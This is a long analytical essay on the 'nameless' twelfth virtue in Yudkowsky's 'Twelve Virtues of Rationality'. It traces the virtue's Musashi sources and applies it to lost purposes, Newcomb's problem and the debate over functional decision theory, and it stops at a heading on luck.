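# The Nameless Virtue: The Void in Yudkowsky's Twelve Virtues of Rationality

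## What the twelfth virtue says

"Twelve Virtues of Rationality" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and senior researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published on his own website in 2006. It describes the qualities of a person who reasons well. Eleven of them have ordinary names, such as curiosity and humility. He calls the twelfth nameless and gives it a label of sorts, "the void", only in the closing list. Roughly, it means that a reasoner should aim at the correct answer itself and treat every technique, authority and definition of rationality as possibly wrong.

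The forum LessWrong dates the essay 1 January 2006, probably as a placeholder, since two of Yudkowsky's older essays also carry 1 January dates. That date puts it some months before his *The Martial Art of Rationality* (2006), the first of several hundred blog posts he wrote over the next three years. Many of them appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgment. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces a genre of "rationalist writing" to that blog's comments section. Yudkowsky spun LessWrong off from the blog in 2009, and the people and institutions that grew up around these sites are the rationalist community. MIRI's *Rationality* (2015) gathered around 340 of the posts into six books. In *Mere Goodness* (2015), the collection's editor, Rob Bensinger, lists "Twelve Virtues" as a stand-alone piece in the fifth book, which covers moral theory and practice.

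Yudkowsky calls a person's beliefs a map and the world they are about the territory. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009), he gives the example of a mental model that puts a bookcase where none exists, so you go over to get a book and are disappointed. He defines epistemic rationality there as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. He sometimes shortens the second definition to "winning". The twelfth virtue, as he words it in 2006, is mostly about the accuracy of the map, even though he takes its central image from a passage about killing a man.

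Each named virtue gets a paragraph. Curiosity is a desire to know that only an answer can end. Relinquishment is giving up any belief that the truth would destroy, and lightness is doing so at once instead of resisting the evidence step by step. Evenness is holding welcome and unwelcome claims to the same burden of proof. Argument is honest dispute with people who may correct you, and empiricism is tying beliefs to what one expects to observe. Simplicity is leaving out details, since each is another chance to be wrong. Humility is preparing for one's own errors; Yudkowsky writes that confessing them and then doing nothing is boasting. Perfectionism is refusing to tolerate an error once one has noticed it. Precision is shifting a belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants, and scholarship is studying many sciences.

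The other eleven virtues already serve the truth, but Yudkowsky's two examples of a green sky help show what the twelfth adds. Under evenness, someone cheats by writing "And therefore, the sky is green!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper and only then filling in the arguments above it. Under the twelfth virtue, the person who believes the sky is green is conscientiously following the rules of rationality as they understand them, but the rules themselves are faulty. Relinquishment and humility come close to covering this case, but a person could practice both by a bad standard and never notice.

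### The passage in order

Yudkowsky begins with a quotation from Miyamoto Musashi, the seventeenth-century Japanese swordsman who wrote *The Book of Five Rings*. Musashi writes that the most important thing when holding a sword is "your intention to cut the enemy, whatever the means". A fighter who parries, springs or touches the enemy's sword must cut him in the same movement, and one who thinks only of parrying will not manage to cut him.

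Yudkowsky applies this directly to reasoning, saying that every step must cut through to the correct answer. Taken literally, that is too much to ask, because long proofs have steps that settle nothing alone. He himself, in discussing the virtue of simplicity, allows for a chain of a thousand links that arrives at the right conclusion if every link is sound. His next sentence is easier to accept because it concerns the reasoner's intention, which should be "carrying your map through to reflecting the territory". On that reading, the virtue rules out steps that people treat as ends in themselves, a failing he later wrote about under the name of lost purposes. For example, someone can skillfully search an opponent's argument for flaws without ever asking what they should now believe.

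In the next and harshest line, Yudkowsky writes that if the answer is wrong, it is futile to protest that one "acted with propriety". This seems unfair to careful people with bad luck. A commenter under his essay *Why Truth?*, first posted in 2006 and since revised, gives the example of an iron that has approached your face 107 times and was cool each time, but is hot the 108th time. The belief that it would be cool was false, yet hard to fault. Protesting this is futile because it doesn't prevent the burn, but the protest can still be true, and you need not be guilty of anything. In *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky criticizes people who protest their propriety instead of learning from the mistake. Sometimes there is little to learn. A forecaster who gives each of many events a 90 percent chance should be wrong about one in ten of them. This is why the word "systematically" matters in Yudkowsky's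 later definitions. A method is bad if it goes wrong too often over many cases, and a single miss is weak evidence of that.

Next he asks how people can improve their conception of rationality. He says they can't do it by telling themselves that it is a duty to be rational, because a sense of duty only hardens whatever conception they already have. His example in *Why Truth?* is Spock from *Star Trek*, whom many people see as a model of rationality. Spock is always calm, but he tends to give the ship a 2.234 percent chance of survival when it survives nine times in ten. A viewer who admires Spock and tries harder to be rational will only become more like him. Yet Yudkowsky grants in the same essay that people who want to reason better than hunter-gatherers need deliberate rules of thought, and that these rules start out as explicit injunctions much like propriety, so he cannot be telling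 anyone to discard them.

The mistaken conception in the twelfth virtue is cruder. A pupil thinks that being rational means believing the words of the Great Teacher, who announces that the sky is green. The pupil looks up and sees blue, but decides that rationality still means believing the Teacher. Yudkowsky writes that the pupil thereby loses a chance to discover the mistake. He advises asking whether the sky is blue or green instead of whether a thing is "the Way", a term he borrows from East Asian traditions for the practice of reasoning well. The pupil can answer the question about the sky by looking, whereas answering the one about the Way means consulting the mistaken conception.

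He then applies the same suspicion to descriptions he favors himself. People may try to name the highest principle "the map that reflects the territory" or Bayesian decision theory, the mathematics of choosing by probability and value, but they may be describing it incorrectly.

The passage ends by saying that after many years of practicing techniques under strict constraint, a person may glimpse the center, see that all techniques are one technique, and move correctly without feeling constrained. Yudkowsky says only that this may happen, and he offers no evidence for it. The virtue's label comes from a second Musashi quotation, on the Way of the Void. Yudkowsky probably means that evenness, precision and the other virtues stop looking like separate rules once a person sees what each is for, much as a parry and a strike are both ways of cutting the enemy.

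### The naming argument

The remark about misnaming the highest principle contains the most careful reasoning in the passage. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Any description of the highest standard of reasoning may be mistaken, including the best one available.
2. Checking the description against itself will not expose the mistake.
3. Checking it against the thing it tries to describe can expose the mistake.
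4. Therefore anyone who wants to know whether their standard is mistaken has to check it against something outside the standard.

Yudkowsky does not defend the second premise in 2006, but he does in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Suppose a sheet of paper states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The two statements support each other perfectly, but the second is absurd. If that sort of support were any guide, a person could learn the masses of atoms in a living room with the blinds drawn. The premise still needs a small repair, because a wrong standard can pass its own check if it is consistent but fails if it contradicts itself.

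The pupil's standard of rationality is to believe the Teacher, so by that standard it is rational to believe what the Teacher says about the sky. If the pupil asks whether the standard itself is right, the Teacher presumably says that it is. Every check the pupil can run from inside the standard favors the Teacher, and would have done so whatever color the Teacher had named. Then the pupil looks up and sees that the sky is a different color. From this the pupil can conclude that reasoning well does not consist in believing the Teacher.

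That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, though. Tinted glasses would also explain a blue sky, and eyes are not always more reliable than authorities. Yudkowsky agrees on the second point. LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* condenses one of his 2007 posts to the claim that peer-reviewed journals deserve more trust than one's own eyes and ears. But authorities differ in how they come to be trusted. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says that if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had proved right about everything else, he would take seriously its statement that God was its source. A record like that is an outside check, but no record can count against the Teacher, because the pupil has made him right by definition.

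Yudkowsky tells the reader to compare the description with "that which you did not name". An obvious objection to the third premise is that the reader needs some idea of the unnamed thing to make this comparison, and any such idea would seem to be another description, as fallible as the first.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on definitions contains a good answer. A scientist who has only begun to investigate fire does better to point at a campfire and call it the hot, bright stuff over there than to define fire as a transmutation that releases phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that early chemists believed in. Pointing identifies the fire without relying on any theory of it, so a theory can then be found false of that fire. With reasoning, one can point at success and failure. *Why Truth?* gives the examples of an airplane that drops out of the sky and a walk to a grocery that turns out to have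 no chocolate milk. Practical goals like these create what Yudkowsky calls an "outside criterion of verification", because people can notice that they have failed without being able to describe perfect reasoning.

That seems right as far as it goes, but it is a little awkward that Yudkowsky lists "experience of success and failure" among the names that may be mistaken. Success can also mislead. Another commenter under *Why Truth?* gives the example of a job applicant who overrates their chances, feels confident because of it, and so does better in the interview. If the test is getting the job, the false belief passes. Somebody has to decide which successes are evidence about the map, and they will use the standards they already have.

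Yudkowsky accepts this in the 2008 essay. People can only examine their minds using those same minds. He imagines beings who expect that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using a way of thinking that never seems to work, they reply that it has never worked for them before, which they take as a reason to expect it to work now. Failure can correct only a reasoner who already treats it as a bad sign. Most people do, more or less, and he thinks natural selection explains why. So the naming argument offers people a way to improve on the reasoning they start with, but it does not guarantee improvement from every possible starting point.

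The more practical worry is feedback. A swordsman learns within a second whether he has cut. According to LessWrong Wiki's summary of *The Martial Art of Rationality*, Yudkowsky concedes that skill in rationality is harder to verify than skill in a physical martial art. The same wiki's summary of a 2007 post on debiasing, or training oneself out of predictable errors, gives part of the reason: the benefits are mostly things that did not happen, such as lottery tickets not bought and cults not joined. On a question that will take fifty years to settle, the pupil cannot check his answer by looking, as he could with the color of the sky. He can test a standard on questions with quick answers and hope that it carries over to slower ones, but whether it does is another belief about reasoning that is hard to check.

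### Before the other eleven

Yudkowsky puts the nameless virtue at the end of the essay but writes that it comes before the rest. A critic in The New Atlantis remarks that it "transcends mere numbering", but mistakenly calls it "the Way". By "before", Yudkowsky probably means that this virtue justifies the others. Evenness and precision are virtues because they help the map match the territory, and if one of them stopped helping, a reasoner should fix it or drop it. Yudkowsky treats simplicity this way in the 2008 essay. He discusses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, which is closely related to his seventh virtue. He asks how well it works in practice and whether this looks like the kind of universe in which it would work. A learner reaches the nameless virtue last, because only years of using the techniques can show what they have in common.

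Curiosity could also be put first, since Yudkowsky calls it the most foundational motive for seeking truth in *Why Truth?* But he adds that curious people may not stay to verify their answers once the mystery has gone, and that campfire tales of gods and heroes satisfied curiosity well enough for a very long time. So a curious person needs the check as much as a dutiful one does.

The twelfth virtue fits oddly in a numbered list of instructions, because a reader who checks beliefs against the sky on Yudkowsky's advice is still following a teacher. But the virtue doesn't contradict itself, since readers can also check the results of following the rule "check your rules against results." A worse problem is that a nameless standard is hard to refute. Whenever a technique fails, a defender can answer that the technique misdescribed the virtue, so no failure counts against the virtue itself. Yudkowsky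 nearly admits this in 2009, when he writes that he uses "rationality" as a normative term for desirable patterns of thought. By that definition, no bad pattern can count as rational, but for the same reason the definition doesn't help readers identify the good ones. Readers need the eleven named virtues for that, because those are specific enough to be shown wrong.

The last of these, scholarship, leads into the nameless one. Yudkowsky urges the reader to study the mathematics and science of reasoning, then warns against studying nothing else. The Art needs "a purpose other than itself", he writes, because otherwise it would circle back on itself forever. The naming argument explains the warning. People who study reasoning only to reason better about reasoning can check their standard only against itself. If they also want to build an airplane, they will eventually find out whether their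 reasoning was good.

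## The source: Musashi's sword and his void

Both of Yudkowsky's quotations match, word for word, Victor Harris's English translation of Miyamoto Musashi's *A Book of Five Rings* (1974). Musashi finished this manual of swordsmanship in 1645, the year he died. He was born in 1584 and spent much of his life as a ronin, a samurai without a lord. By his own account, he struck down his first opponent at thirteen and fought about sixty duels without losing before he was thirty. The earliest record of these fights is a chronicle his pupils compiled a generation after his death, so some of the stories are probably legend.

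Looking back on his duels at thirty, Musashi decided that he had not won because he had mastered strategy, his word for the warrior's craft. He thought he might owe his victories to natural ability, to heaven or to the weakness of the other schools. He kept studying and, he writes, came to understand the Way of strategy at fifty. Musashi saw that even sixty wins left other explanations open, though a duel seems like an ideal outside check on a method because the loser can't talk his way out of it. Another possible explanation, which he doesn't list, is that he was a lucky survivor among the many ronin who wandered Japan and fought duels in those years. A man with the same method and worse luck would probably have died before he could write a book about it.

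Musashi began writing in a cave on Mount Iwato in October 1643, according to *The Book of Five Rings*, an essay by William Scott Wilson, another of the book's translators. (Harris gives 1645 here too, apparently by mistake.) Wilson adds that the founders of many rival schools claimed to have learned their techniques from gods, demons or dreams. One of them, Ito Ittosai, shut himself in a shrine for seven days and nights and came out with a style of fencing. Musashi based his own style on experience, observation and reason, and advised respecting the gods and buddhas without relying on them. This makes him a fitting source for a passage that warns against the Great Teacher, although his own teaching is rather commanding.

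The five books take their names from the five elements of Buddhist cosmology. In the Ground Book, Musashi introduces strategy as a whole and compares a commander to a foreman carpenter, who has to know which timber suits which part of a house. The Water Book teaches how to handle the long sword, and the Fire Book covers combat. In the Wind Book, he criticizes other schools; the Japanese character for "wind" also means "style". The Book of the Void comes last and fills a single page. Musashi addressed the work to a pupil. He thought the same principles govern a duel and a battle with ten thousand men on each side.

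### Where the quotations come from

In the virtue labeled "the void", the passage about cutting comes from Musashi's Water Book, under the heading "Attitude No-Attitude". The sentence about the Way of the Void comes from his Ground Book, where he outlines the five books. The virtue doesn't quote the Book of the Void itself. In the outline, Musashi promises that this last book will show how to follow the true Way according to nature. He hardly keeps the promise, since the book contains nothing about rhythm or hitting an enemy.

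Yudkowsky quotes the cutting passage again in *Lost Purposes*, this time with its final sentence, "You must thoroughly research this." A footnote there cites a 2003 edition from another publisher, but the wording is still Harris's.

### Five attitudes and one cut

Musashi recognizes five attitudes, or stances, for holding the long sword: Upper, Middle, Lower, Left Side and Right Side. The side attitudes are for places with an obstruction overhead or to one side. Each attitude goes with a method of fighting. From the Left Side, for example, the swordsman hits the enemy's hands from below as the enemy attacks. If the enemy tries to beat the sword down, the swordsman parries that stroke and cuts across from above his own shoulder.

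Musashi then writes that there is no need for attitudes. If you lower the sword a little from the Upper attitude, you are in the Middle one, and if you raise it you are back in the Upper. The Lower attitude, raised a little, also becomes the Middle, and a side attitude turned toward the center becomes the Middle or the Lower. The five are therefore names for positions that run into one another, and a swordsman who is thinking about the cut will pass through them without stopping to adopt one. He should hold the sword in whatever position lets him cut well, given the place and the enemy. In the next passage, which Yudkowsky quotes, Musashi explains that the intention to cut matters more than the position.

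In the Wind Book, Musashi gives another reason for disliking attitudes. He calls attitude "the spirit of awaiting an attack", which suits a castle garrison, but a duelist should take the lead. This reason doesn't carry over well to thinking, because pausing over a question doesn't make it harder to answer. The reason in the Water Book does carry over, because a method that suits one question may not suit the next.

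Musashi still keeps the five attitudes. He assures the reader that no others exist, tells him to train in all five repeatedly, and promises the reader that he will always win with them. Yudkowsky likewise keeps the eleven named virtues.

Translators differ over how much Musashi demands. In Harris's version, whenever you parry, "you must cut the enemy in the same movement", so a parry without a cut is a failure. In William Scott Wilson's milder 2001 translation, parrying, slapping, striking and holding back are all "opportunities to cut him down", so a parry can succeed if it makes a cut possible and the swordsman takes the chance.

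Musashi's techniques fit the milder version better. In one form of the first method, the swordsman parries and then cuts in a separate movement. He knocks the point of the enemy's sword downward, keeps his own sword where it is, and cuts the enemy's arms from below only when the enemy attacks again. If Yudkowsky had worked from Wilson's translation, he might have written that every step of reasoning is an opportunity to reach the correct answer, which is easier to believe of a long proof.

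### What Musashi means by the void

In the Book of the Void, Musashi writes that the void is nothingness and lies outside human knowledge, but that people can know what does not exist by knowing what does. This is obscure, and Harris's note that "void" is a Buddhist term for the illusory nature of worldly things helps only a little. The next lines are much clearer. People think that whatever they do not understand must be the void, and Musashi calls this bewilderment. Warriors, he adds, make the same mistake about their own craft. (A plain-text copy of the translation, Miyamoto's *Go Rin No Sho*, lacks that sentence.)

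Musashi writes that to attain the Way, a warrior must study other martial arts, practice "day by day, and hour by hour", and sharpen both perception and sight. The true void is there when the clouds of bewilderment clear away. So the void is probably just a state of mind free of confusion.

Yudkowsky could have made good use of this page. Leaving a virtue unnamed invites readers to admire it because they don't understand it, and Musashi warns against that. The warning would also have suited the virtue of curiosity, under which Yudkowsky writes that the glory of a mystery is to be solved. Musashi also says that people who have not realized the true Way may think that everything is correct and in order. The Great Teacher's pupil is in much the same position before he looks up at the sky. According to Musashi, someone who looks at things objectively, "from the viewpoint of laws of the world",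 will see that various doctrines have departed from the true Way. But he gives no example of looking objectively, so it is hard to tell how far he would have agreed with Yudkowsky about what counts as a check.

### From the enemy to the world

Yudkowsky keeps Musashi's idea that all techniques serve one purpose, and his hope that long practice will end in natural movement. He drops the Buddhist background, which would fit poorly with a virtue about matching a real world. He also drops the enemy, which changes what it means to succeed. Musashi's swordsman succeeds by changing the world to suit his intention, so Musashi tells him to irritate and terrify his opponent and to make him "obey your spirit". A reasoner can't do this to a fact such as the color of the sky, and succeeds by changing a belief to suit the world.

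The swordsman also knows from the start where the blade should end up. A reasoner with a target that definite is likely to rationalize, and under the virtue of evenness Yudkowsky warns against arguing for one side, "for if you knew your destination, you would already be there". Where the swordsman intends to cut the enemy, the reasoner therefore has to intend to reach whichever answer turns out to be right, which is harder to keep in mind than a physical target.

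Unlike Yudkowsky in the 2006 passage, Musashi does not treat success alone as enough. He distinguishes cutting, which is resolute, from slashing, which merely touches the enemy. A slash remains a slash, he writes, even if it is strong and the enemy dies instantly. He also tells the pupil that a kill not based on what he has learned "is not the true Way". These remarks fit someone who reasons badly but gets the right answer. Yudkowsky's line about propriety concerns the opposite case, in which someone reasons carefully and gets a wrong answer. A student who guesses the answer to a sum correctly has no reason to trust the next guess. The word "systematically" in Yudkowsky's later definition excludes the lucky guess, but nothing in the 2006 passage does.

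### Staying alive

A commenter on *Lost Purposes* who practices medieval fighting arts objects to the cutting passage. The commenter writes that a fighter's first goal is to stay alive and unharmed, so a parry can make sense without a cut. Someone who ignored the enemy's blade could land many cuts and still be killed. Sometimes the aim is to disarm a man and capture him. The commenter still accepts defending and attacking in one movement as a good general guideline.

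Another commenter with experience of medieval swordcraft replies that Musashi's fights were about honor and went to the death. A fighter has time for only one goal, and one who hesitates between surviving and killing will die. Between equals, the one bent on killing will probably win, because he takes more risks.

This is partly wrong about Musashi. He recommends two swords "especially if you want to take a prisoner", and he teaches a stroke, the Red Leaves Cut, for making the enemy drop his weapon. As for the risks, a fighter who takes more of them may win more often and still die sooner. Harris describes a secret teaching of the Itto school, which was to cut the opponent just as he cuts you and abandon your life in doing so. Musashi defines the Way of the warrior as "resolute acceptance of death", so he might have accepted that trade, but readers who would not accept it have a good reason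 to discount his advice.

A third commenter thinks the objection misses the point, because nobody parries for the sake of parrying and the passage is about remembering the purpose behind each move. This is the most sensible way to read Yudkowsky's use of the passage, but it weakens the advice. If a parry that only keeps you alive also serves the purpose, then "cut" means "do whatever your goal requires", and you no longer have to cut in the same movement as the parry.

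Reasoners face a similar conflict between avoiding error and finding truth. Someone can avoid false beliefs by believing almost nothing, or gain many true ones by believing almost anything. In his discussion of precision, Yudkowsky imagines one person who says a quantity is between 1 and 100 and another who says it is between 40 and 50. If it is 42, both are right, but he prefers the second answer because it was more useful and faced a stricter test. If it had been 55, only the first person would have been right. The wide range protects against error but gives little information, like a parry without a cut, and sometimes it is the best anyone can do.

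Probability makes the conflict less sharp, because someone can put the quantity between 40 and 50 with 70 percent confidence instead of choosing between a bold claim and a safe one. But people still have to decide how to spend their time. An hour spent looking for mistakes in an old result can't be spent on a new question, and which is better depends on how much damage a mistake would do. An engineer who certifies bridges should mostly look for mistakes, which is the equivalent of parrying. Yudkowsky's virtue of humility allows for this, although his sword metaphor favors the attack.

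### The nameless Way

The word "nameless" is Yudkowsky's. Musashi doesn't apply it to the void, and he readily named his techniques, such as the Flowing Water Cut and the Chinese Monkey's Body. He comes closest to the idea in the Water Book, where he writes that language cannot explain the Way in detail but that a reader can grasp it intuitively.

The opening of the Daodejing, an ancient Chinese text and a founding text of Daoism, is a closer match. It begins by saying that the Way that can be spoken is not the eternal Way, and that the name that can be named is not the eternal name. It then calls the nameless the origin of heaven and earth. Yudkowsky similarly places his nameless virtue before the others and warns that people who "speak overmuch of the Way" will not attain it.

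Daoist ideas could have reached Yudkowsky through the literature of the sword. Harris notes that Musashi's word for the Way is the equivalent of the Chinese "Tao". *Japanese Conceptions of Technique and Educational Theory in Neko no Myojutsu* (2026) concerns a martial text, often regarded as an introduction to Daoist thought, that the samurai Issai Chozan wrote in 1727. But Chozan wrote some eighty years after Musashi, and nothing in the twelfth virtue suggests that Yudkowsky drew on him. Yudkowsky names Musashi twice in the essay but does not mention the Daodejing. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, he explains the origin of another term he borrowed, a samurai word that came to mean a desperate effort, and says that he tries not to praise the East too much. Unless he has said somewhere that he had the Daodejing in mind, its resemblance to the twelfth virtue is only a parallel.

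The two texts also disagree about whether a description can succeed. The Daodejing holds that the Way that can be spoken is never the eternal Way, so every description of it fails. Yudkowsky writes only that "perhaps" a description is incorrect, so Bayesian decision theory could turn out to be the right name, and he tells the reader how to look for a mistake in it. They differ on desire as well. The Daodejing's first chapter adds that people without desire see the Way's hidden subtlety, while those with desire see only its outer edges, but Yudkowsky's first virtue is itself a desire, a burning itch to know.

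## Two later applications: lost purposes and Newcomb's problem

The university student near the start of *Lost Purposes* (2007) lacks a desire to know. The student works hard at a course but intends to forget it all after the exam, and carries on because a job requires a degree and the degree requires the course. Yudkowsky calls this a lost purpose, meaning a step towards a goal that people keep taking after it has stopped serving the goal.

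He contrasts the student with someone who drives to a supermarket for chocolate. Opening the car door is worth something to the driver only because it helps him get the chocolate. If the chocolate is worth 10 to him and there is an 80 percent chance that the supermarket has some, the trip is worth 8, less the trouble of driving. Once he learns that the supermarket has sold out, opening the door is worth nothing, and he doesn't keep doing it. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely lose track of plans they made themselves.

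They do much worse when a plan is split among many people. An organization can only reward what it can measure today, so it may pay someone each time they open the car door, and that person has no reason to care whether anybody gets chocolate. He writes that one Soviet factory beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and that another counted cut but unassembled leather as a shoe. The officials above them didn't look closely because they wanted to report success too. He gives no source for these stories, though the pattern is familiar. He says something similar happens in American schools, where preparing for mandatory tests crowds out teaching. In a survey he cites from the San Francisco Bay Area, 80 percent of kindergarten to fifth-grade teachers reported spending less than an hour a week on science, and 16 percent reported spending none.

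The factory managers, however, filled the quota they meant to fill and hadn't forgotten anything. Shoes dropped out of the plan because nobody who made the decisions needed any. Telling a manager to keep his mind on the cut would not have helped, because he was aiming for the bonus. Yudkowsky's remedy for the schools is to make the politicians attend them, which changes who suffers from a bad decision and has little to do with how well anyone concentrates.

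Musashi's advice fits better when a single person is confused. Yudkowsky repeats the passage on cutting and asks how a swordsman could lose track of his purpose with the enemy in front of him. He answers that the swordsman learned to fight from someone else. A swordsman who had worked out the whole art himself would know why he parries at one moment and springs at another, but a pupil may know only that he is supposed to, so he fails to notice when the usual method won't work. Yudkowsky wants reasoners to know their own rules as well as the self-taught swordsman would, and to see each rule as "cutting through to the truth".

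One of his own examples shows why this understanding is useful. Many journals publish a result only if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5 percent of the time. A researcher who knows only the rule might test twenty useless drugs, publish the one that passes, and see nothing wrong with it. Anyone who knows that the rule is meant to keep out flukes will expect about one fluke in twenty tries. Still, few people can explain every rule they rely on, and a beginner who dropped every rule whose purpose was unclear would drop some good ones.

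Yudkowsky sees the same failure in people who compose wishes for an imagined AI to grant, because they don't ask what makes a wish seem good to them or whether the AI would judge it the same way.

### Two boxes

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses a puzzle in which people agree that the goal is money but disagree about which choice best serves that goal.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In Yudkowsky's version, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of you and flies away. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. Omega put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take only the closed box. It has played this game 100 times and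 predicted correctly every time.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that Omega is right with probability *p* whichever choice you make, and that you treat your choice as evidence of what it predicted. Your expected payoffs are then:

- closed box only: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

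Taking only the closed box is better on average when 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000, or *p* is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

The philosopher David Lewis worked out this threshold, but he would take both boxes no matter how reliable the predictor was. Lewis (1979) explains in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that whether you get the million does not depend on whether you take the thousand. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. You may not know which column you are in, but Omega has already left and nothing you do now can change which one it is. This argument follows causal decision theory, in which only what a choice causes matters. The calculation with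 *p* belongs to its rival, evidential decision theory, in which what a choice indicates also matters.

Yudkowsky describes taking both boxes as the dominant view in decision theory, which is true among specialists. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of PhilPapers' 2020 poll, 73 percent of 48 decision theorists favored both boxes and 21 percent favored one. The gap was smaller among all 1,071 philosophers who answered, with 39 percent favoring both boxes and 31 percent favoring one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

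### The spirit of winning

Yudkowsky would take only the closed box. He can imagine a being that rewards people for having a certain gene, or for choosing an option because it comes last alphabetically, and he would accept a loser's complaint against such a being. But Omega pays everyone who takes only the closed box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky concludes that people are free to reason in any way that wins, "without attachment to any particular ritual of cognition". He uses "ritual of cognition" to mean a fixed procedure that people follow because they think it is the proper way to reason.

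For support he quotes Musashi's description of his own school as "the spirit of winning, whatever the weapon and whatever its size". Musashi is talking about long and short swords, and Yudkowsky applies the idea to methods of reasoning, including his favorite, Bayesian reasoning. In 2006 he had warned only that Bayesian decision theory might be the wrong name for the highest principle. Here he writes that he would have to abandon Bayesian reasoning if it systematically earned less than some alternative because of the choices it led to.

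Yudkowsky protects one rule, though: "Every rule is up for grabs, except the rule of winning." This is hard to square with the nameless virtue, because "experience of success and failure" was one of the names that might describe that virtue incorrectly. Newcomb's problem is also an awkward place to make the exception, because the two sides disagree about who is winning.

Two-boxers know that they leave with less money. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that they never had a choice about the million, because there was no million to take when they chose. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops this reply through two invented game-show contestants. One of them, Chloe, takes both boxes and argues that a fair comparison would give each player a full closed box equally often. On those terms, she finishes $1,000 ahead every time. Chloe pays attention to the money, as Yudkowsky tells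 his readers to do, but she also considers how much each player had a chance to take.

Yudkowsky's best answer concerns envy. He quotes the philosopher James Joyce, whose character Rachel takes the thousand dollars but admits she wishes she were the type who refuses it. Joyce thinks this is consistent because she is wishing for the options such a person has, not endorsing the refusal. Yudkowsky thinks you shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone when all you envy about them is a choice you could also have made. He compares Rachel to someone who jumps off a cliff and complains that those who stayed put had an unfair advantage. But jumping causes the fall, whereas taking the open box does not empty the closed one. The comparison therefore assumes that Rachel's choice caused her loss, which she denies.

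He also gives a version with higher stakes, in which your daughter has a disease that is 90 percent fatal. The open box holds a serum with a 20 percent chance of curing her, and the closed box may hold one with a 95 percent chance. Most parents would want very badly to find the closed box full. (His essay "Something to Protect" is also about caring about something more than about being reasonable.) But if the contents are already settled and the serums don't interfere with each other, taking both can only help her. The example makes the causal answer harder to accept but doesn't show that it is wrong.

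The Great Teacher's pupil could settle his question by looking at the sky, but observation can't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because both sides already agree about how much money everyone has. Lewis regretfully called it a standoff in which each side can consistently keep its own view of what the riches prove. Yudkowsky grants that he has no knockdown criticism of causal decision theory and is mostly explaining his attitude.

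The right choice may depend on how Omega makes its predictions. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a predictor could beat the threshold with ordinary statistics about things like age, grades and place of birth. He would take both boxes in that case, which seems right, because leaving $1,000 behind doesn't change where you were born. Nearly perfect prediction, he argues, would require simulating your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the box gets filled. Taking one box is then the right choice under causal decision theory. Omega has made 100 correct predictions, so it seems to be the second kind of predictor. If Neal is right, Yudkowsky is correct to take one box, but people can make the same choice without giving up causal reasoning.

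### Rational and worse off

Even causal decision theorists agree that you should commit yourself to taking one box if you can do so before Omega examines you. Yudkowsky adds that an AI able to rewrite itself would do this if it expected to face the problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory that requires no such commitment. Under this theory, a person should choose as though they were determining the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's model of them. Someone who reasons this way takes one box because they expect an accurate model of them to have done the same.

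Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He holds the standard view that a person can choose rationally and still do worse than someone irrational. Suppose a secret would ruin you, and a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people wants $1 to keep it. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone the people they expect to refuse. As Schwarz puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the blackmailer has made the demand, so he thinks refusing is insane.

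In a similar case from the 2017 paper, a blackmailer demands $1,000, and refusing will cost you $1,000,000. She targets everyone who would pay, plus the 0.09 percent of refusers she mistakes for payers. Refusers lose $900 on average, because most never hear from her, while payers lose $1,000, so refusing is the better policy. Paying would be better if her error rate rose above 0.1 percent. But anyone who has already received her letter loses $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying. Both calculations are correct. They differ because Yudkowsky and Soares start counting before she decides whom to target, and Schwarz starts when the letter arrives.

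In the comments under his post, Schwarz grants that selfish people who followed the new theory would often do better on average across a population. He prefers to compare theories over a wide range of decisions, however people came to face them, but says he can't prove that his test is better. He also suggests that pride could bring the same benefit, since a person too proud to give in to blackmail has a good causal reason to refuse, and blackmailers will avoid that person too.

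Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded part of the objection. A mind reader could give a million dollars only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so no theory can do best in every problem. They claim only that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the person behaves in that situation. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff doesn't depend on why you take one box.

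Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the payoff also depends on what is in the closed box, which is outside your control. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game might punish anyone who acts as a copy of you would, so that you would always lose even though the game responds only to behavior. The rule of winning therefore needs another rule about which contests count, and that rule seems as open to correction as any ritual of cognition.

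### Luck

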